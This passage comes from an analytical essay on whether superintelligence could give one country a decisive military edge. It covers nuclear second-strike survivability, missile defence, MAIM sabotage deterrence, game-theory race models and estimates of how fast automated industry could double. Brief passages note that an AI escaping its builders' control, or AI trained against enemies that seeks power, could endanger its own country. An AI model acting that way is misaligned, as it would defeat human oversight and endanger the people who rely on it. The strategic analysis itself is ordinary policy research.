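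The Gulf War is an imperfect guide here, partly because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also already owned its advanced weapons in large numbers, its crews had trained with them for years, and its aircraft had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack began. A country whose AI had just designed a better tank would gain no advantage in battle until it had built the tanks and trained people or machines to use them.

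### Inventing weapons and building them

A leader might dominate by inventing new weapons or by building familiar ones in enormous numbers, and Aschenbrenner expects both. He describes robot factories producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, which would let the leader win by quantity alone. The timing would depend on how fast automated factories multiplied.

New weapons need less production, but most still need some. A new missile or sensor has to go through prototypes and tests before a factory can make it in useful numbers. Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker needs little equipment beyond the data centres that run the AI. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. AI may do better than human hackers have, but the attacker would still need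 other forces ready to exploit the damage before engineers repaired the network.

Better AI might also make weapons much cheaper. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by about 90%, even without better robots. Much of the price of a rocket or satellite goes to engineers, lawyers and compliance staff. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

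Pimpale supports his estimate with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, but those accounts imply a smaller saving. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of the companies' spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of their present budgets on making and launching rockets. To cut total costs to a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some of this reduction to come from cheaper components, and he thinks military products have more paperwork to eliminate than commercial ones.

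### What a decisive advantage would require

Katzke and Futerman ask what would have to be true for superintelligence to be decisive, without trying to settle whether it would be. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. Rivals would also have to fail to stop the project, and they might well try if they could see years in advance where it was heading. And the leader would have to be able to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. America might win an all-out war with China today, for example, but it is not willing to lose a major city to do so.

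Meeting all of these conditions at once would be hard. The systems that might defeat a nuclear arsenal include thousands of satellites and interceptors, which take years to build and which rivals can watch going into orbit. A cyberattack can come without warning, but a leader that relied on one would risk its cities on software it could never fully test against the real target.

### Whether AI could find every missile

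Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), think AI probably won't take this capability away.

In an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could protect itself from nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications between the rival's leaders and its nuclear forces, or build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back.

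Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that scan for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the sensors found.

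Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. An attacker would also have to place many sensors in waters the defender patrols. The defender could jam them, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

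The attacker would need to find nearly all of a rival's submarines, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survived. The attacker would need a success rate of 99.9 percent per submarine to bring that chance down to 1 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a flaw in the attacker's method might let several submarines escape together.

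Submarines have been easier to find at times. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The United States never used this opportunity to attack, which would also have required destroying the Soviet Union's land-based missiles and bombers at the same moment.

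Pimpale is less confident that submarines will stay hidden. He thinks the main obstacle to tracking them has been cost, and that cheap satellites could sweep the oceans with radar and lasers. The lasers might find even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres deep, though only in clear weather. The same radar satellites could look for the missile trucks that Russia and China move around their countries. The trucks are easy to destroy once found, but crews can hide them in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting.

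Missiles in fixed silos aren't hidden, but they survive because an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and because their owner may launch them before the attack arrives. Better accuracy would make direct hits easier, and missiles fired from nearby submarines could shorten the warning to about ten minutes. Pimpale adds that very accurate weapons could be much less powerful, so a successful first strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. He thinks governments might accept that number. That estimate assumes the other side doesn't manage to fire back.

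Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and the Carnegie researchers is about how much time a rival would have to respond. If AI progressed slowly enough, the rival could build more missiles, decoys and submarines. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid takeoff could change this. But however fast the AI improved, the leader would still have to build its satellites and drones, and the rival would have at least that long to react.

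### Missile defence and command

If a first strike destroyed most of a rival's arsenal, defences would only have to stop what was left. Suppose the rival had 500 warheads, the strike destroyed 95 percent of them and the defences stopped 90 percent of the rest. On average, two or three would get through, and each could destroy much of a city. Aschenbrenner finds it encouraging that Israel and its allies intercepted a reported 99 percent of the roughly 300 missiles and drones that Iran launched at Israel in April 2024, but the same failure rate against a nuclear attack would allow far more damage.

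Attacking has usually cost less than defending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must spend $10 to counter every $1 its enemy spends. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by cutting the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. The leader could then afford to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as American planners proposed in the 1980s.

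But interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only some are near a particular launch site at any moment. If one in 20 were within reach, the leader would need 20 for every missile its rival could fire at once. At $100,000 each, those 20 would cost $2 million, twice as much as the missile. The rival could also add cheap decoys, or use weapons that don't pass through space.

Cutting a rival's communications seems better suited to AI, because it may require little hardware. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack a warning system, though he thinks flaws discovered by AI might confuse it or delay a response. Countries also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

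An attacker would have to trust its AI on all of this. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe it if told that an AI knew, with complete certainty, where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. A president who had seen the system succeed for years in peacetime might. But the rival would try hardest to deceive the system in a crisis, and the president could not rehearse the attack.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a first strike safe. Rodriguez reports that Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that AI might spur arms races and force leaders to respond dangerously fast. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a slightly more hopeful view, that rivals may be able to use the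 same technologies to restore the balance, though it is not yet clear how.

### Numbers, control and political will

A better AI might give little military advantage if the rival's AI was nearly as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that AI advances through a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, which would be hard to keep if rivals could steal its models.

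Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a country might design excellent weapons long before it could manufacture them quickly. This is a good objection to the idea that a few months' lead in software would be enough, but it is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects robot factories that could mass-produce weapons. However, China might build such factories faster than the United States. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

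The leader would also have to control its own AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every other military would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control. The rapid progress that would give the leader its advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could use it at home, perhaps to carry out a coup.

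Military superiority doesn't always decide wars. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent some $2.3 trillion on its war there, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Most wars are limited, and a country may lose because it cares less about the outcome than its enemy does. Winter-Levy thinks that in disputes between nuclear powers, too, the willingness to take risks matters more than the size of an economy or army. America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but its power over Russia is limited because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over something it cares about enough.

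However, a country that could fight with robots might need less resolve, because it would lose fewer soldiers and less money. The war in Afghanistan is also a poor comparison for a war that one side thought it had to win to survive. And a leader that could prevent nuclear retaliation would no longer face the risk that makes resolve so important.

### Why a rival might strike first

If a government believed a foreign AI project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before then. Katzke and Futerman suggest the government might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, ordinary missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the leader would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

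Aschenbrenner also expects tremendous incentives for first strikes in the short period before the leader gains impenetrable defences. He proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years. Once China and others realised they could not win, America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on their own AI. The lead would also let America pause for months, if necessary, to make its AI safe.

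But a rival that knew it was going to lose might attack. Katzke and Futerman think it would hold back only if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought it had a good chance of winning. A country already in the race is unlikely to misunderstand what superintelligence could do. The leader would find it difficult to hide its progress because the project would use so much electricity and equipment. That leaves a close race, in which neither side would have time to spare for safety.

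Better protection of the leader's models against theft might also increase the risk of war. A country that might have been content to keep up by stealing them would then have more reason to use force.

Aschenbrenner's offer would be more attractive to a rival that trusted it, because the rival would be accepting permanent inferiority in exchange for a promise the leader could later ignore. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the leader would make that promise binding, and Katzke and Futerman don't discuss whether a leader could do so.

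### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed that governments use the threat of attack to prevent a race to build superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, each major power would be ready to sabotage any rival's attempt. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb the project's data centres only as a last resort. Since every country would expect its rivals to sabotage its own project, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

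MAIM requires governments to believe that superintelligence might be decisive and that their rivals believe this too, but it doesn't require proof. A government that didn't take this idea seriously might push ahead with a large AI project without realising that another country was prepared to bomb the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare this to the danger in a nuclear crisis that someone hasn't received an order or a warning.

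They also doubt that the arrangement would last. Bombing a data centre can't stop researchers elsewhere from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. After enough progress, a country might be able to build superintelligence without a huge data centre for its rivals to find.

The milder forms of sabotage might stop working sooner. A government could guard its best AI project closely and use AI to repair flaws in its software. Its rivals could then credibly threaten only missile strikes, and they might launch one because they were wrong about what was happening inside a particular building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that countries might train their AI systems to work against foreign enemies, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They do not reject MAIM altogether, because a few years' delay could be valuable for safety research and diplomacy. They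 can't tell whether MAIM would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

Pimpale argues that sabotage would work only if it came early, because a leader far enough ahead would already have trained the AI it needed. A rival would therefore have to act before it could be sure the danger was real. He also doubts that a treaty could replace sabotage, since the leader would gain little from limits that mainly helped its rival.

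### Models of the race

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when countries would race. Katzke and Futerman treat the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Each country would therefore rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

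The low payoff for racing alone is an assumption that reflects Katzke and Futerman's belief that even a successful race would probably end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy. Someone who thought a controlled superintelligence was likely would put that payoff much higher and might not see a trust dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a RAND model that includes both possibilities. Two identical countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them builds it first. The winner gets a benefit A and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk of catastrophe. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a probability x of winning, which is less than one half. Both countries do better by accelerating,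 whatever the other does, if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 24, so the outcome depends on whether c is more or less than that:

| Choices | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

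With a cost of 10, both countries accelerate and get 50, although they would have got 60 if neither had accelerated. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With a cost of 40, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does best to be cautious too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because it would then get 20 instead of −4. Abraham and colleagues conclude that greater awareness of the risks would help only if each country could also verify what the other was doing.

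Caution is easier to sustain in a version of the model in which countries choose repeatedly, especially if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Every version assumes that both countries agree about the risks and rewards. They also all assume that catastrophe is no more likely when both countries accelerate than when one does, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might be.

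Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts later, when a race is already under way and each country must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage that an unsafe one would do to each country. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

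Other country: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a country prefers. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is, but it is profitable only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

For example, suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, costs $1 trillion to deploy and would do $100 trillion of damage to each country if it went wrong. A country would prefer to go first if a safe AGI was worth more than $2 trillion, but it could expect to come out ahead only if a safe AGI was worth more than $102 trillion. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the possible damage doubled, the upper limit would rise to $202 trillion and the lower limit would stay at $2 trillion.

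This result assumes that one of the two countries is about to deploy. If a safe AGI was worth $50 trillion, the country that deployed would expect to lose $26 trillion and its rival $50 trillion, but neither would lose anything if both waited. Tan therefore compares the race to a nuclear standoff, in which both sides survive as long as both wait, and a more destructive war gives them a stronger reason not to start one. The RAND model gives the same result as Tan's once a rival has accelerated, because both countries then face the expected loss from catastrophe whatever the second one does. If a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely, however, that loss would depend on the second country's choice, and each country would again have some reason for caution.

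Tan also considers a country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. This belief gives the country another reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as the possible damage increases, so the people most worried about catastrophe might be in the greatest hurry.

Both models depend heavily on the size of the winner's prize. In Tan's model, if the loser could expect a share S of the benefits, the value at which countries start wanting to go first would rise from I/π to I/((1 − 2S)π). With a share of 40 percent, the $2 trillion in the example would become $10 trillion, and with an equal share there would be no reason to hurry. A government that believed Aschenbrenner might take great risks to be first, even if he was wrong about what superintelligence could do, but it would see little point in them if it expected its rivals to copy AGI within months.

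## How fast automated factories could multiply

Most predictions of a decisive lead assume that automated industry could double very quickly. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimated how much output would rise in the first of their three stages and how fast machines would double in the other two. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, has since estimated the doubling time in much more detail from US government statistics.

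### From AI supervisors to nanotechnology

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and get advice at every step, while AI plans production for the whole factory. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Workers would become twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce.

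The evidence for this is thin. The first two factors compare average workers and firms with the best ones, and multiplying them counts some gains twice if the best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers. The new manual workers would also need machines, because by the production formula given earlier, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by only 59 percent. Binder's figures for management are also much lower. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

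In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI control might make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. But the estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on.

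The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and replaced six workers earning $40,000 each would do so in five months. But making more robots would also require new factories, and finishing those within weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would do the engineering almost for free. They trust this method less than the first. Their appendix also gives a more cautious final estimate than their main text, an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years".

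The robots would then get cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly costs fell as production grew in other industries, and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and each of the first three took a year, the next three would take six months each, the following three would take three months each, and so on. After about six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling in less than a week. If it took five doublings instead of three, reaching that doubling time would take about ten years. All this assumes that factories and power stations get cheaper as fast as robots do.

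The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Smaller objects are generally quicker to build, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Populations of bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. They consider flies and rats better guides than bacteria, because an animal with a brain can do more complicated things, and conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

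Biology shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that such things could run an industry. A fruit fly eats food that plants have already made, and it doesn't have to smelt metal or build a turbine. Davidson and Hadshar call their whole analysis a rough research note. Their one-year estimate at least starts from the prices and output of existing factories, while their nanotechnology estimate assumes machines that nobody knows how to build.

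### An economy that copies itself

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but used today's production methods. He starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters use. Binder divides the economy into 398 sectors and adds data on the buildings and machines each one needs and how fast they wear out. He then looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies this equation:

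x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each sector produces in a year. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, such as the coal that goes into steel. Dx replaces worn-out buildings and machines, and gBx is the new buildings and machines that every sector needs to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for people to consume. The largest possible g is called the von Neumann growth rate, and only one mix of sectors can achieve it.

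Suppose an economy consists of machines worth $100. In a year, they produce enough to cover their materials, replace the machines that wear out and add $60 of new machines, so the von Neumann rate is 0.60 a year. Because each new machine immediately starts making more machines, the economy grows by 82 percent in a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. Binder uses the earlier equation for a growing stock of machines with everything reinvested, but applies it to hundreds of kinds of capital at once.

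Binder replaces the human workers in each sector with robots and computing. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of a data centre, does the thinking of about 130. The figure of 130 is based on the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 per worker.

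The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week factories run. One of Binder's two figures comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks plants how much they could produce in an emergency, with staff day and night but normal stops for maintenance. The other assumes that every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Emergency use | Non-stop use |
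|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Each row adds one item to the rows above it, and the doubling times are in brackets. Binder's main result is that a fully automated economy that reinvested everything could double in nine months to 1.2 years. If plants kept to their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.45 a year, or 0.23 if some output were consumed, and doubling would take up to three years.

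These rates describe physical output. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) avoids GDP because the prices used to calculate it would change radically. In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5 percent of output today to 20 percent and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent, while robots and data centres together would make up only about 2 percent.

Despite that small share, the cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but his tables show that, before any delays, it would cut the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

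### Waiting for buildings

A half-built factory uses up steel and concrete but produces nothing, and the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. If every new machine in the $100 example took a year to start work, the growth rate g would have to satisfy:

g = 0.60 × e^(−g)

The solution is about 0.40, so a one-year delay would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.7. Binder adjusts for delays in the same way for the whole economy, using an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He counts the average delay as half the construction time because builders use materials gradually, so six months corresponds to buildings that take a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

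Much longer delays would slow growth without stopping it. If buildings had an average delay of two years, as if each took four years to construct, the rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. But the new nuclear plants and transmission lines that NCEA described take five to ten years, which is longer than anything in Binder's table. Binder expects robot crews to build much faster than people do, and they might, unless permits and lawsuits take up most of the time.

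### The check on 18 countries

American industry might be unusual, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He used coarser data and assumed free labour and present operating hours. After he excluded Ireland and Britain, whose data were unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The rate for the United States was also 0.54, lower than the 0.61 he found with the finer American data.

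The method therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But the results imply that French factories could copy themselves nearly twice as fast as German ones, which is probably wrong. Much of the difference may come from how each country's statisticians value machines and buildings, in which case the results for any single country could be wrong by a similar amount. The most important missing country is China, which isn't in the OECD. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

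### How long the change would take

Today's economy couldn't start growing at these rates right away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of the series, Binder uses a simpler model with 71 sectors to work out the quickest way to change over without reducing anyone's consumption below its present level. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start out small. Energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's physical size, takes longest of the important sectors.

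With emergency use, half of output reinvested and half-year construction delays, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. Even with no delays and all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to convert existing factories quickly, as governments do in wartime. In Binder's model, taking apart buildings and equipment to reuse them saves a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which is of little use for making machines, and most of the rest makes things that people still need. A government willing to cut living standards might free up more capital, and it could build weapons before it had doubled its energy supply.

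A leader's advantage in size would therefore grow slowly at first. If energy production took four years to double, a country nine months ahead of an equal rival would have about 14 percent more energy on average during those years. Once both countries were doubling production every 1.2 years, the leader would have 54 percent more. The gap in machinery could open sooner and might matter more for making weapons.

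Binder also considers a small group of investors who build a separate robot economy and reinvest everything it makes. If they put in 13 percent of GDP each year, about the share America now invests in physical capital including housing, total output doubles in around five years. If they put in 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve years. A project could therefore start small and still transform the economy, but it would need a far longer head start than any AI company has today.

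### Reinvesting everything or half

How much people consume affects growth almost as much as how well the machines work. Binder estimates the effect with a standard formula for how a society would divide output between present and future:

Growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the von Neumann rate, and ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, partly because they might not live to see it. η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists' estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. Binder's slower rates, 0.32 and 0.57, correspond to values of about 0.10 for ρ and 1.5 for η, with people reinvesting a little over half of net output.

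If people feared a catastrophe and ρ rose to 0.30, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.32 to about 0.19, and doubling would take 3.6 years. If they reinvested a fifth of net output, doubling would take nearly six years. That would still be much faster than any rich country grows today, but well below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. He imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so the second grows at 0.40. After two years the first is about 2.2 times as large as the second, and after five years it is over seven times as large.

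A follower that reinvests more could therefore overtake the first mover. Suppose the leader automates nine months before a rival of equal size, but consumes half of what it could reinvest. The leader is 1.35 times as large as the rival when the rival begins automating. If the rival reinvests everything, it catches up in another nine months.

But that contest starts after both economies have switched to making machines. In Binder's model of the transition, with half-year delays, reinvesting half of output doubles energy production in 4.3 years, and reinvesting more shortens this only to 4.1 years. Until there are more factories that make machines, there is little to spend extra savings on, so a government that demanded great sacrifices in the first few years would gain little growth.

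### Faster methods

Binder's first two estimates assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, which its managers chose because workers were expensive and had to be on site. The third part of the series allows those methods to change, but only to techniques that already exist or once did. An automated company wouldn't need offices, staff canteens or trucks with driver's cabs. It would also have less reason to buy durable equipment. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger by the end of a 30-year machine's life, so a cheap machine that wore out in a few years would usually be a better investment.

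Some old production methods would suit robots better than new ones. American manufacturers spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed to make each ton of steel. If labour were free, American methods would now allow less than half the growth rate they would have allowed in 1947. A 1947 steel mill with robots in place of its large workforce might therefore expand faster than a modern one.

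Binder estimates that these changes together would raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, and cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is most confident about the gain from removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers. That change alone gives a rate of 0.88 a year, allowing for delays, which he assumes AGI has shortened. The gains from old methods are less certain, because he could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors across the decades.

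In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the sectors that would limit growth. He calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. An economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the longest payback time among its sectors.

| Sector | Payback time today | Payback time with solar power |
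|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Every sector depends on the others, so the whole economy grows much more slowly than these times would suggest. Its maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with today's solar panels, which are expensive because they have to last for decades. Free energy would raise the rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

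Binder also sketches a solar power system designed to be copied quickly. Its panels are very thin and need to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it could take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. After adding the energy to build the factories and the time to make everything, he estimates that the system could double in 16 days at best.

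This is an upper limit on growth that the economy might never approach. Binder developed the design with help from an AI model, Claude, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Energy would also be only the first obstacle. Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips might take much longer to multiply because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing.

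### What the tables leave out

Input-output tables describe production in far more detail than a model with a single kind of capital, but broad categories still hide some inputs. The data on buildings and machines cover only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors gets the average for its industry. A chip factory, for instance, is treated as needing no more capital per dollar of output than other electronics factories. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, said he doubted that chips would hold growth back, but admitted that he hadn't investigated in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector.

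The tables also record averages, while an expanding industry has to find new sites, water and port capacity. Binder raises the cost of mining as deposits get worse, but otherwise assumes that the hundredth steel mill costs the same as the first. He also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything in its tables, but it depends on imports such as ASML's lithography machines. The growth rates don't include the time a country that lost access to these machines would need to learn to make its own.

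Binder assumes that someone has already paid for the research behind AGI and capable robots, and that an artificial worker needs about as much computing as a brain. He concedes that growth could be much slower if each worker needed far more computing, though he expects the cost to fall before long. Robots as skilled as people might also take years to develop after AI can do every office job. In that case the doubling times would apply only once the robots were ready, and a rival might have its own AGI by then.

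Some jobs might be hard to automate. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At a doubling every 1.2 years, that would take about five years. This assumes that most people could learn the remaining tasks. If those tasks require rare skills, such as tuning a chip factory's equipment, production could stall much sooner.

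Politics is the hardest part to model. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because a state that banned robots would see its neighbours get rich. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, he also argues that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. Vasco Grilo, who shared the episode on the EA Forum, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely one is (Grilo 2026). This criticism is fair, since an input-output table can show how much steel a robot factory needs but not whether voters will allow one.

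Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a delay of a few years could easily decide a race in which one country leads another by nine months.

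## Whether minerals, fuels and energy would run short

Doubling the world's buildings and machines with today's methods would take about as much copper as miners have produced in all of history. In estimating how fast automated industry could grow, Binder allows for this by raising the cost of mining and fuel. But companies might also be unable to open mines and power stations quickly enough, even with plenty of ore in the ground. After enough doublings, an economy would run out of places to collect sunlight or would overheat the planet, however much metal it had.

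### Copper

Reserves are the ore that companies could mine profitably today, while resources also include poorer deposits and undiscovered ones. The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) estimates copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 times what mines produced in 2025. Companies keep finding more ore, so this doesn't mean copper will run out in 43 years. USGS (2025) also estimated reserves at 980 million tonnes, although mines produced 23 million tonnes between the two estimates. As of 2015, known deposits held about 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper, and undiscovered ones perhaps another 3.5 billion.

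Miners tend to use up the best ore first. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much further this grade would fall as the economy grew. He assumes that nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes mined so far is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need another 800 million. He also assumes that a mine needs equipment in proportion to the rock it processes:

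Equipment per tonne of copper, relative to today = today's grade / future grade

If the ore grade fell from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, mines would need to process twice as much rock, with twice the equipment, to produce the same amount of metal.

| Size of the economy | New copper needed | Grade of the ore | Equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
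| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

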